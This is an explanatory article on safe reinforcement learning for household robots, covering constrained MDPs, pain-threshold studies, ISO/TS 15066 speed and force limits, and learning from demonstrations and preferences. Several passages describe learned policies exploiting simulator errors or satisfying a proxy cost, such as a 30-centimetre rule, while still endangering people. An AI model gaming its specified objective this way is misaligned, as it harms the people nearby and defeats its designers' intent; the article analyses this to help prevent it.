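# Safe reinforcement learning for robots near people when the reward and the constraints cannot be written down

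## What has to be specified, and why it resists being written down

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Safe reinforcement learning also requires that the machine not cause certain harms, either while it learns or once it is in use. This requirement hardly arises for a program that plays chess, but for a robot that shares a room with people it matters at least as much as the task and is much harder to state.

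Most robots at work today avoid the problem by doing one thing in one place. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, most of them single-purpose machines for repetitive jobs such as spray-painting cars. More versatile robots are still unreliable, but their numbers are rising fast. About 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024, and one projection for 2026 is about 82,000. These robots may end up working beside people who have no training with machines, in rooms that no engineer has inspected.

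A simple example is a robot arm on a kitchen counter that puts away clean dishes from the dishwasher while a person cooks in the same kitchen and reaches past the arm for a cup. Sometimes a child is underfoot.

### The terms of the problem

The kitchen's *state* at any moment is the position and speed of each joint of the arm, the positions of the dishes, and the position and movement of the person. The arm takes an *action*, usually a small movement command, and the state changes. A *policy*, written π, is the rule the arm uses to choose its next action from what it senses. In current work it is usually a neural network. The arm never senses the whole state, since a cupboard door may hide the child. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the policy as acting on a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states that the robot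 updates from its past actions and observations.

The *reward function* r scores each step, for instance one point for every dish that reaches its proper shelf and a small deduction for every second that passes. The total over a run is the *return*. People move unpredictably and wet plates slip, so the same policy earns different returns on different days, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, use a convenient notation for this. J(π, f) stands for the expected total of any function f of states and actions when the policy π is in control, so the expected return is J(π, r). (Many formulations also shrink later scores by a discount factor slightly below 1.)

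Safety enters through a separate *cost function* c, which scores harm or danger at each step: say 1 for a step in which the arm strikes the person and 0 for every other step. A *constraint* is a requirement that the policy must meet whatever reward it could gain by breaking it. Together these make up the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, the standard model in the field:

maximise J(π, r) over all policies π, subject to J(π, c) ≤ d

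Here d is the largest expected total cost that the designer will accept. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. A problem may have several cost functions, each with its own limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this limit on expected total cost among the most popular ways to express safety, partly because cost then has the same mathematical structure as reward.

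Limiting only the expected cost weakens the promise considerably. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) call a limit above the minimum possible cost a soft constraint, because it permits very costly actions if they are rare enough. With d = 0.01, an arm that strikes the person once in a hundred runs is within the limit. Setting d to the minimum, usually zero, makes the constraint hard, and then no run may incur any cost. The choice matters because robots repeat their movements so often. Rachman and colleagues point out that a machine that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes daily.

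Even setting d = 0 only states a requirement. In the formulation in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the constraint must hold under the true dynamics of the world, which the learner does not know, so it has to estimate J(π, c) from some kind of experience.

### Learning in simulation and learning on the robot

If a robot learns in a real kitchen, its mistakes affect the person there. Its policy is close to random at the start of training, and it learns that a movement is harmful by making it. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, describe real-world trials as expensive and dangerous, and add that they contain few of the rare events that may matter most. A human supervisor can stand by and take over whenever the robot enters a hazardous state. But Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement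 Learning*, note that supervisors must be constantly vigilant, that they tire and react late, and that their cost limits how long and how widely anyone can train robots.

Most training therefore begins in simulation, where a blow to the head injures nobody and one computer can run thousands of robots at once. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between the simulated and real environments the reality gap. They warn that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting errors in the model, which makes moving it to a real robot potentially dangerous for anyone nearby. Some of the gap is physical. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots after initial training in simulation, lists sponges and poured water, both common in kitchens, among the things that are extremely hard to simulate accurately.

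The gap between simulation and reality is probably widest for people. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators typically represent a person as a simplified agent with predefined movements and a few basic reactions, and a policy may exploit errors in that model. If the simulated person always steps back when the robot's arm approaches, the policy can learn that it is safe to keep moving the arm forward, but a real person carrying a pan of hot water may not step back.

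A newer option is to train inside a world model, a neural network trained to predict how a scene will change. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies on sequences that such a model generates, without risky exploration in the real world. Sinha and colleagues see promise in the approach but caution that world models are poor at predicting situations missing from their training data. This matters for injury because robot data sets consist mostly of successful expert demonstrations, and collecting dangerous examples may itself endanger people.

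Simulation lets a robot make its mistakes in software, but someone must still decide beforehand what counts as a mistake. A simulator can calculate that the gripper made contact with a forearm at a force of 40 newtons, but not whether that force is acceptable.

### Three obstacles to a formula

Physical safety has an accepted formal definition, which Sinha and colleagues give as avoiding an unsafe subset of the physical states of the robot and its environment. Engineers have used it successfully for decades. But the unsafe subset is hard to write down, because the robot may be unable to measure the harm, the harm may depend on context that positions and speeds leave out, and the list of hazards may be endless.

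Pain is an obvious thing to limit, but a robot arm can at best sense force. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, pressed square aluminium blocks against six places on the arms of 11 men, raising the force by about 5 newtons a second until each man flipped a switch to signal slight pain. Just above the elbow, the average force at this threshold was 19.6 newtons for a block 7 millimetres wide, 63.6 for one of 14 millimetres and 32.2 for one of 24. A force of 40 newtons would therefore be below the average threshold for the middle block but above it for the other two. The thresholds also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 45 newtons for the middle block at that spot. Older people tend to feel pain at lower pressure, and emotional state also affects the threshold.

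Pain from sudden blows also depends on shape. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) swung a pendulum against the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32. Pain typically began at a lower force when the striking surface was sharp, and the researchers doubt that one limit for each part of the body can serve robots of varied shapes. Neither experiment included a woman, a child or anyone older than 58, so they provide little evidence about several of the groups most likely to be in a kitchen.

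Fright is even harder to detect with a sensor. Sinha and colleagues observe that a robot that never harms anyone can still make people feel unsafe, for example because they cannot predict what it will do. Researchers seldom measure this. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that used people's feedback to train a robot, and only one of them had measured how safe people felt.

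A single virtual-reality experiment by Coroiu and colleagues suggests that designers can miss people's unease even when they ask about it. In the experiment, 44 people sorted crates beside humanoid robots and judged whether their robot co-worker had kept sufficient distance from others. Some could give a verdict whenever they liked, and the rest were prompted after every third crate. The prompted group gave more verdicts, about nine per person against five, and 93% of these were favourable, against 78% in the other group. But the unprompted verdicts matched people's later answers about how safe they had felt far better. The prompted verdicts may have been more favourable because each prompt arrived just as a piece of work was complete. The wording may also have contributed, since the robots always stopped a metre away from anyone and the distance was therefore technically sufficient.

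Comfort can be expressed mathematically. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) defines a subset of the safe states in a CMDP in which the robot does not disturb the people around it, so a policy can be "uncomfortable but safe", but someone still has to specify which states belong to that subset.

Context is a separate difficulty that better sensors for pain would not remove. Suppose the arm carries a spoon from the dishwasher to the drawer, passing 20 centimetres from the person's hand, and then carries a knife along the same path at the same speed. A cost function that depends only on distance and speed must score the two movements alike. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) sorts requirements that depend on context into three types: those about the relation between objects (no cup of water above a laptop), those about how the robot moves (slower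 with a knife in the gripper), and those about how it holds an object (a full cup stays upright).

The relevant fact may also be out of sight or in the past. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm stays well clear of the pitcher, but the cord drags it off the table. In another example, a robot has to know whether it finished rinsing paint out of a folded cloth, because it can't tell by looking at the cloth.

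A robot can cause an injury after it has stopped moving. WorkSafe New Zealand, a government safety regulator, lists knives placed blade-up in a dishwasher as a cause of cuts to kitchen workers. In 2003 a five-year-old girl in Kentucky died after she fell onto a knife in a dishwasher that her grandmother was unloading, and Snopes' *Child Falls on Knife in Dishwasher* (2003) found similar deaths in 1997 and 2001. Such deaths are rare, but a robot arm creates the same hazard if it pauses halfway through the cutlery with the door down and a blade pointing up. A cost function that counts only collisions with the arm would not penalize this.

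A designer can respond by expanding the state to include what each object is, what it contains, who is nearby and what happened earlier. Sinha and colleagues consider this extremely challenging, and a complete list of the resulting constraints infeasible. Their examples include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and mixing bleach with ammonia when asked to clean a kitchen. A room with a hundred kinds of object has 4,950 pairs of them, even before considering contents, temperatures or the age of the person present. Nearly all the pairs are harmless, but somebody would have to find the ones that are not. The claim that the list has no end is a plausible judgement based on examples like these, not on a count of hazards.

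A few broad rules cannot replace the long list, although moving slowly, keeping a metre away from people and never lifting anything sharp would certainly prevent many injuries. An arm that keeps a metre from everyone in a narrow kitchen will spend much of its time standing still, and one that never lifts knives will leave them in the open dishwasher. Stopping can also be unsafe. Tsai and colleagues point out that a robot that abandons a task while holding a full container still has to put the container down somewhere.

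### From the reward to the constraint

The CMDP improves on the simplest alternative, which is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. To set the penalty, the designer has to guess how many well-stacked plates should offset one blow to a person. A CMDP instead lets the designer set a limit on harm that applies however many plates the robot stacks.

It does not, however, supply c, so the difficulty of specifying the reward becomes a difficulty of specifying the cost. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. The reward is easy to specify, since it can be the time taken to reach the destination. But the cost function would have to penalise every aggressive lane change and risky overtaking manoeuvre, account for every surrounding vehicle and pedestrian, and settle questions on which people's judgements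 of safety differ. Qadri and colleagues likewise compare specifying constraints by hand with the older problem of designing rewards.

Suppose an engineer programming the kitchen robot sets c to 1 whenever the gripper comes within 30 centimetres of the person, and sets d to zero. A policy can satisfy this constraint while swinging a carving knife past the person at 31 centimetres, or stacking glasses where they will fall on the next person to open the cupboard. The guarantee still holds in both cases because it applies to c, not to the harm itself. Tsai and colleagues separate the intended safety requirement from its implemented representation because a check shows only that an action satisfied the representation, given the evidence available at the time.

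If nobody can write c in full, designers need a substitute. Engineers can limit quantities the robot measures, such as distance, speed and force, though these follow harm only loosely. People can teach the robot by showing it what to do or by judging what it has done. Chirra and colleagues have an evaluator label stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe, then fit a cost function to the labels. A program can also infer a constraint from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task, by assuming that someone who repeatedly passes up an easier route probably has a reason to avoid it. Models trained on text and images can propose constraints for scenes that no engineer foresaw, because people have written a great deal about everyday dangers such as knives or bleach near children.

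## Fences, then limits on speed and force (to 2016, revised in 2025)

For decades, engineers protected people from industrial robots with fences, and opening the gate stopped the robot. Because the fence kept people out of reach, engineers did not have to work out how hard a robot could safely strike someone.

Fences could block the view of the work, which Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) give in *Kollaborierende Roboter* as one reason people tampered with safety devices. They report that tampering with these devices repeatedly caused accidents. Fences also limited what firms could automate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) points out that many jobs need a person to step in from time to time, which a fence prevents while the robot is running. Manufacturers responded with collaborative robots, or cobots, which are typically light arms with rounded edges and extra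 sensors.

ISO's safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for the robot and another for its installation in a workplace. In 2016 ISO supplemented the 2011 edition with ISO/TS 15066, which contains numerical limits for robots that share a space with people. TS stands for "technical specification", a voluntary document that the committee expects to turn into a standard later. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots called it "not quite ready for primetime" in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016).

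ISO/TS 15066 describes four ways for a robot to share space with a person. The robot can stop whenever a person comes in, or it can move only while the person guides it by hand. Neither is much use for an arm that has to put dishes away by itself while someone cooks. The other two are speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. Both let the robot and the person move at the same time.

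### Keeping a distance

In speed and separation monitoring, the robot tracks its distance from the nearest person and must come to rest before the two can touch. The distance it has to keep is the protective separation distance, which ISO defines as the shortest permissible distance between any hazardous moving part of the robot system and any person in the shared space. It may be fixed or may vary as the robot and the person move. ISO/TS 15066 calculates it as a sum:

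S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person can cover between the measurement and the robot coming to a stop. S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, while its computer processes the measurement, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. The other terms allow for imperfect sensing. C is how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it, Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position, and Z_r is the possible error in the robot's.

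Suppose the kitchen arm moves at 1 metre a second towards a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second. The arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to brake evenly to a halt. In that time the person covers 64 centimetres, while the arm covers 10 before it brakes and 15 as it brakes. With 20 centimetres added for sensing errors, the arm has to begin stopping when the person is 1.09 metres away. Control theorists use the term backward reachable tube for the states from which the robot can no longer rule out harm, whatever it does. The states in which the person is closer than 1.09 metres are a rough, cautious estimate of that tube.

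Most of the 1.09 metres comes from the person's movement, which the robot cannot control. Slowing down still helps, because a slower arm stops sooner and gives the person less time to approach. At 0.25 metres a second, with the same reaction time and braking rate, the required distance falls to about 0.51 metres. An arm can therefore slow gradually as someone approaches and stop only when they come very close.

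The sensing terms cover errors in locating a person the sensors have detected, but not a person they have missed, such as the child behind the cupboard door. The method also doesn't rule out contact, since a person can walk into an arm that has already stopped. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, raise the case of someone who suddenly runs into a stationary robot, and ask what the robot could have done to remain "safe".

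### Limiting the blow

Someone who reaches past the arm for a cup is much closer than 51 centimetres, so under speed and separation monitoring the arm would have to stop. Power and force limiting instead allows contact between the robot and a person but limits how hard it can be. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, notes that this mode lets a robot work without fences.

Force is hard to limit directly because a fast-moving robot may injure someone before it can react to the contact. ISO/TS 15066 therefore converts the maximum acceptable force into a maximum speed before contact. It uses a very simple collision model in which the robot is a single mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k.

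When the robot arrives, the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part begins to move. The force peaks at the moment when both move at the same speed, because after that the spring no longer shortens. Momentum is conserved, so this shared speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). Subtracting the kinetic energy at that moment from the energy at the start leaves ½μv², where μ is the *reduced mass*:

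μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The missing energy has gone into the spring. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k), so setting the two amounts equal, with F at its permitted maximum, gives the speed limit:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

An arm may move faster if it is lighter or can hit only soft tissue. Zanella and colleagues observe that ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same formula by assuming that the robot and the body part do not bounce apart, though in real collisions they often do. They show that the assumption is unnecessary, because the limit applies only to the peak force and any bounce happens after the peak.

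*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's values for a blow to the chest as a maximum force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The robot's effective mass, m_R, is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. If the kitchen arm has 18 kilograms of moving parts and carries a 1-kilogram stack of plates, m_R is 10 kilograms and μ is 8 kilograms. With the stiffness converted to 25,000 newtons per metre, v_max is 140 / √(8 × 25,000), or 0.31 metres a second.

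That result uses the limit for sustained pressure. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force, on the grounds that tissue tolerates a brief load better. With a limit of 280 newtons, the arm may strike the chest at 0.63 metres a second. The tissue then absorbs about 1.6 joules, roughly the energy of a one-kilogram bag of sugar dropped from 16 centimetres.

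The person in the kitchen may have their back against the counter and be unable to recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating m_H as infinite in such cases, which raises μ to the full 10 kilograms. The speed limit becomes 0.28 metres a second at 140 newtons, or 0.56 at 280. It is unclear which limit applies, because ISO/TS 15066 defines contact as *quasi-static* if the body part can be trapped and *transient* if it can recoil, but also separates the two by duration. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how readings of the specification affect risk assessment, points out that a short blow to a trapped body part meets part of each definition, and sets out four interpretations of the same contact.

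Another weakness is the rule that estimates the robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus the load. The rule ignores the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, which both affect the effective mass. According to Zanella and colleagues, experiments have shown that the rule is often too cautious and slows robots needlessly. But in postures where the effective mass is greater than the rule assumes, the calculated speed is too high and endangers the person.

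The force limit also depends on contact area, because biomechanical studies usually yield a maximum pressure, which engineers multiply by the area to get a force. Zanella and colleagues explain that the tabulated forces typically assume an area of no more than 1 square centimetre, so a contact area of 2 square centimetres would permit twice the speed. The pain tests by Lucas and colleagues give some reason to doubt this scaling, since just above the elbow the largest block caused pain at a lower average force than one with about a third of its area.

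### The people behind the numbers

ISO/TS 15066 aims to prevent pain, which generally begins well before injury. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), the specification does not allow unintended contact to go beyond the onset of pain or to cause even slight injuries. Researchers can also measure the onset of pain in volunteers, which they can't do with fractures.

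The largest study behind the limits took place at the University of Mainz between 2011 and 2014. Muttray and colleagues recruited 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in the metal industry. A machine pressed a square plunger with rounded edges, about 1.9 square centimetres in area, against 29 places on each person's body. The force rose by 5 newtons a second at most places, but by 2 at the temple, jaw muscle and neck because these are more sensitive or easier to injure. Participants pressed a button when the pressure turned into barely noticeable pain, and the plunger withdrew. The team measured each place three times.

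Pain thresholds differed greatly between people. At the jaw muscle the median was 15 newtons, but a tenth of participants felt pain at 9 newtons or less and another tenth only at 26 or more. At the pad of the index finger on the weaker hand, the median was 58 newtons, with a tenth of participants at 35 or less and another tenth at 102 or more. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference among these adults. The 12,047 measurements caused 16 small bruises in 10 people. Muttray and colleagues conclude that the thresholds are a safe limit for clamping and squeezing healthy people, but caution against simply applying them to people who are ill.

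The study included no children and nobody over 66. The team excluded the eyes and larynx for medical reasons, women's breasts because of their sensitivity, and the feet because industrial workers wear safety shoes, which few people wear at home. They tested the forehead, temple and jaw, but only with slow pressure. They did not test blows or contact with sharp or hot objects on any part of the body.

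According to Behrens and colleagues, the Mainz results support only the pressure limits for clamping by a fairly narrow part of the robot. The limits for blows, and for clamping by blunt surfaces, therefore came from a survey of earlier literature whose data nobody had verified, and ISO regarded these limits as preliminary. By their account, the 140 newtons in the chest calculation is one of the preliminary limits.

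Behrens and colleagues set out to replace those values. They tested 112 people at 28 places on the body, using a hand-cranked press for clamping and a pendulum for blows. The pendulum weighed 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms, roughly the effective mass of a cobot, and struck a little faster each time until the person reported pain. The physicians advising the team ruled out testing the side of the neck because a blow there could affect vital nerves with unpredictable consequences. Results differed between men and women at some places, and the team concluded that limits should account for this.

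Even when pain thresholds have been verified, someone must decide whose threshold sets the limit. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* describes the third quartile of measured thresholds as the representative value, in line with ISO/TS 15066. Three-quarters of the people measured have thresholds at or below that value, so a robot operating exactly at the limit would cause most of them at least slight pain. In the paper's tests, participants began to feel pain below the specification's limits and reached the most pain they could bear above them. Very few of those who reached their maximum had minor bruises. The limits seem to protect healthy adults from injury by blunt contact fairly well, but they do not reliably prevent pain.

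### The rules at the end of 2026

In 2016, ISO wrote that it expected the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 to evolve, and better measurements appeared in the following years. ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025, but according to Zanella and colleagues, an annex to part 2 repeats those limits unchanged.

Since the 2025 edition, only an application (a particular robot with a particular tool doing a particular job) can count as collaborative. Many buyers had believed that a cobot was safe by design wherever they put it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) also describes a reduced-speed mode in the edition's final draft, in which any contact counts as safe if the robot moves at less than 0.25 metres a second.

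The contact formula suggests that an arm following this rule would also have to back off quickly if it trapped someone's hand. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) uses a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for the back of the hand. With that value, if the 10-kilogram arm traps a hand against the counter at 0.25 metres a second, the force peaks at about 217 newtons. That is below the 280 newtons the paper gives as the limit for the first half-second, but above the limit of 140 after that.

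ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 cover only industrial robots. A robot in a private kitchen falls under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, whose current edition dates from 2014. A revision reached the final approval stage on 24 July 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS. ISO says it covers robots for personal and commercial use and considers the conditions for physical contact with people. The revision was still unpublished on 21 September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

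An engineer can usually make a fixed arm safe by stopping it, but a robot that balances on legs or wheels may fall over if it loses power. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, and warn that one could trap a toddler or an elderly person beneath it. If its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases more than 500 joules, over 300 times the energy in the chest example. Only part of that energy would go into the person underneath, but limiting the speed of the arms would not reduce it.

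ISO is drafting a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. According to the original proposal, available from BSI, the British standards body, no existing or planned ISO standard dealt with self-balancing industrial robots. ISO lists the standard as a committee draft under consultation, several stages short of publication, and Le Fil Robotique found no publication date in September 2026. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It refers makers of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482.

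The law will change before the standards are ready. The European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, and Le Fil Robotique reports that changes to the AI Act's timetable do not postpone it. Manufacturers usually show that they meet such laws by following harmonised standards, which the EU has recognised for that purpose, but none yet fully covers the safety of a walking humanoid. The rules also depend on how a buyer uses the robot, so the same humanoid may need to meet different requirements on a production line and as a service robot.

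### What the limits do for a learned policy

Limits on distance, speed and force are especially useful for robots that learn, because they can hold whatever the policy has learned. An engineer can place a separate safety controller between the policy and the motors. If the policy commands 1 metre a second towards a person's chest and the limit is 0.63, the controller slows the arm to 0.63. It does so on the first day of training and after an update has changed the policy in ways nobody has examined. The engineer has to verify the controller, which is far simpler than a neural network with millions of parameters.

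A speed limit in the controller applies at every step and requires no learning. A CMDP's limit on expected cost offers less protection, because it allows rare violations and the robot has to learn which actions cause them.

The protection still depends on the controller having correct information. If the arm puts down the plates and picks up a 5-kilogram casserole, its effective mass rises from 10 to 14 kilograms and the speed limit for the chest falls from 0.63 to 0.55 metres a second. A controller still set for the lighter load will let the arm move too fast. A factory engineer can usually look up the weight of every part, but a household robot may have to estimate an object's weight after lifting it.

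Safety measures also slow the robot down. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* criticises most force-limiting methods for assuming that contact is always possible, which keeps the robot slow even when the nearest person is far away. Some researchers therefore make the robot switch between the two modes according to its distance from people. The kitchen arm could move quickly while the room is empty, slow down when someone comes in, and keep working gently when that person reaches past it.

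With all of this in place, the arm would be much less likely to bruise an adult who bumps into it. But the calculation assumes blunt contact. Behrens and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on a cobot's surface, and cite a contact area of 0.5 square centimetres as sharp. The edge of a kitchen knife is far smaller, and a force that would be harmless from a padded gripper can drive it through skin. At the 2016 conference that Control Design covered, Nelson Shea asked whether a force-limited robot handling a knife was an acceptable collaborative application. She answered that it needs proper guarding, which could mean putting the fence back for a dishwasher full of cutlery.

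Many other kitchen hazards involve little or no force. An arm can spill boiling water on someone at 0.2 metres a second, and no limit on speed, force or distance covers badly stacked glasses or a knife left blade-up in the dishwasher. Engineers can add a rule for each hazard, such as storing knives blade-down, but they have to think of the hazard first.

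## Robots taught directly by people (from 2004)

A person unloading a dishwasher puts the knives away safely without consulting a list of hazards. Researchers have long hoped to pass such skills on to robots by having people demonstrate the task, correct the robot or judge its behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write a reward function for driving well. They argued that showing a learner how to drive is much easier.

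### Copying demonstrations

*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest form of imitation learning. A person steers the robot arm through the task many times while a computer records the camera images and the person's command at each step. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the command from the images, much as they would train one to label photographs. The method needs no reward function or trial and error.

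The weakness of training a network to copy a person is that the robot's own actions affect what it sees next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that one small error can take the robot somewhere the person never went. The network has no examples from there, so it is likely to make another error and drift further away.

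Suppose a run has T steps, each step costs at most 1, and the network errs with probability ε in the states that the person visited. The chance that it strays from the person's behaviour at some point in the run is at most Tε. Once it has strayed, it may get everything wrong until the end, which costs at most T. Its extra cost compared with the person is therefore at most

T × Tε = εT²

For ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, the chance of straying is at most 1 in 100 and the extra cost is at most 1 per run. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound on the extra cost. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues cite problems in which the cost does grow this fast.

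Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples. The person demonstrates the task and the network trains as before. The robot then acts on its own, and the person supplies the action they would have taken in each state it reached, including those it reached by mistake. The network trains again on all the examples so far, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, the data cover the situations the robot reaches.

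If a policy errs with probability ε in the states its own actions lead to, its extra cost is at most uTε. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover at once, u is about 1. With the same ε and T, the bound is then 0.01, a hundredth of the bound for cloning. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a policy that comes close to this bound after enough rounds, although their guarantee includes an extra term that does not grow with T. The two error rates are also not quite comparable, because it may be harder to train a network to an error rate of 0.0001 on the wider range of states that DAgger collects.

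For safety, the important quantity is u. It is small when an expert can correct a mistake, such as the arm drifting 2 centimetres off its path, and large when the expert cannot, such as the arm dropping a knife on someone's foot. Ross and colleagues note that u can be as large as T in the worst case, and the bound is then no better than before. DAgger's advantage is therefore greatest for mistakes that someone can still correct. Ross and colleagues first tested it on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and a handwriting benchmark, none of which involved danger, but using it on a physical robot requires letting a half-trained policy act.

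Even the εT² bound is optimistic for robots. It assumes that the network usually matches the expert's action exactly, which is possible for chess moves but not for continuous quantities such as joint speeds. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system naturally damps out disturbances. Their main result covers policies that turn each state smoothly into a single action. In simulations of a system designed to be difficult, sending no commands eventually worked better than every learned policy.

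That result does not apply to many current robot policies, because they commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) or sample actions from a learned distribution (as diffusion policies do). Both techniques reduced the error in the simulations. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that simple cloning works well if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, so a demonstrator who varies a movement may be a better teacher than one who repeats it the same way every time.

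### Inferring the reward

Abbeel and Ng did not want to copy actions at all, because traffic is different on every drive. They used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward function that would explain the demonstrations and leaves ordinary reinforcement learning to work out how to earn that reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that an engineer has chosen:

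R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

In the kitchen, φ₁ might be 1 when a plate has just reached its shelf, φ₂ when the gripper is within 30 centimetres of the person, and φ₃ when the gripper holds a blade. The engineer does not know the weights w, but the expected return of any policy is the weighted sum of the features' expected totals over a run. A robot whose expected feature totals match the person's therefore has the same expected return as the person, whatever the weights are.

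The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It looks for weights under which the person outperforms every policy found so far by the widest possible margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list, and repeats the search. When no weights give the person more than a tiny margin, some mixture of the policies on the list nearly matches the person's feature totals. Abbeel and Ng prove that this takes a limited number of rounds. They stress that the method works even if the algorithm never recovers the person's actual reward function.

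That is good enough for performance but can hide a danger. Suppose the person who demonstrates the task spends 5 seconds of each load close to somebody else and 20 seconds holding blades, but never does both at once. A policy with the same totals could spend those 5 seconds holding a carving knife beside someone's arm. To prevent this, the engineer has to think of the hazard and add a separate feature for blades near people. Abbeel and Ng show that if the features miss part of the true reward, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the missing part, which would be very large for a stabbing.

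The demonstrations also fit many different rewards. Suppose that in every recording the person carries knives along the far side of the counter, where nobody is standing. They may be keeping blades away from people, they may prefer that side, or it may be the shortest way to the knife drawer. These explanations predict the same behaviour until someone stands on the far side. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because every behaviour is then equally good. Ng and Russell had noticed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they worked out the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal.

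*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) made the inference of rewards from demonstrations probabilistic. It assumes that people usually, but not always, choose high-reward behaviour, so one clumsy demonstration does not rule out the correct reward. The method still cannot determine which of two features a person cared about if the two always occur together. Researchers later adapted it to infer constraints instead of rewards.

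Inverse reinforcement learning has worked on physical machines. Arora and Doshi's examples include a helicopter that learned aerobatics from an expert pilot, and navigation systems that used recordings of people walking to learn how to avoid bumping into them. Arora and Doshi also warn against judging a learned policy by how often it chooses the same action as the expert. A policy can differ from the expert's in only one state and still fail if the right action there is crucial.

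### Pushes and comparisons

A person can also teach by reacting to what the robot does. Someone who dislikes the path of an arm can push it aside, for instance. An ordinary compliant controller would give way and then return to its original path. A learning robot can instead treat the push as evidence that its reward weights are wrong. If Φ stands for the feature totals along a path, a simple update is

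w_new = w_old + α(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

where α sets how quickly the robot learns. If the push moves a cup of water away from a laptop, the weight on distance from laptops rises. The weight on height above the table rises too if the push also happened to lift the cup, so the robot may draw the wrong lesson. The method also requires someone to touch a moving arm, which is sensible only if force limits already make the arm safe to touch.

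Comparing two clips takes less effort. A person watches two short recordings of the robot and picks the better one, and a neural network learns a reward that explains the choices. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised this for deep reinforcement learning in 2017. The usual model assumes that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two clips. If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts that 88% of choices will favour A. People can make such judgements about movements that they could not perform themselves.

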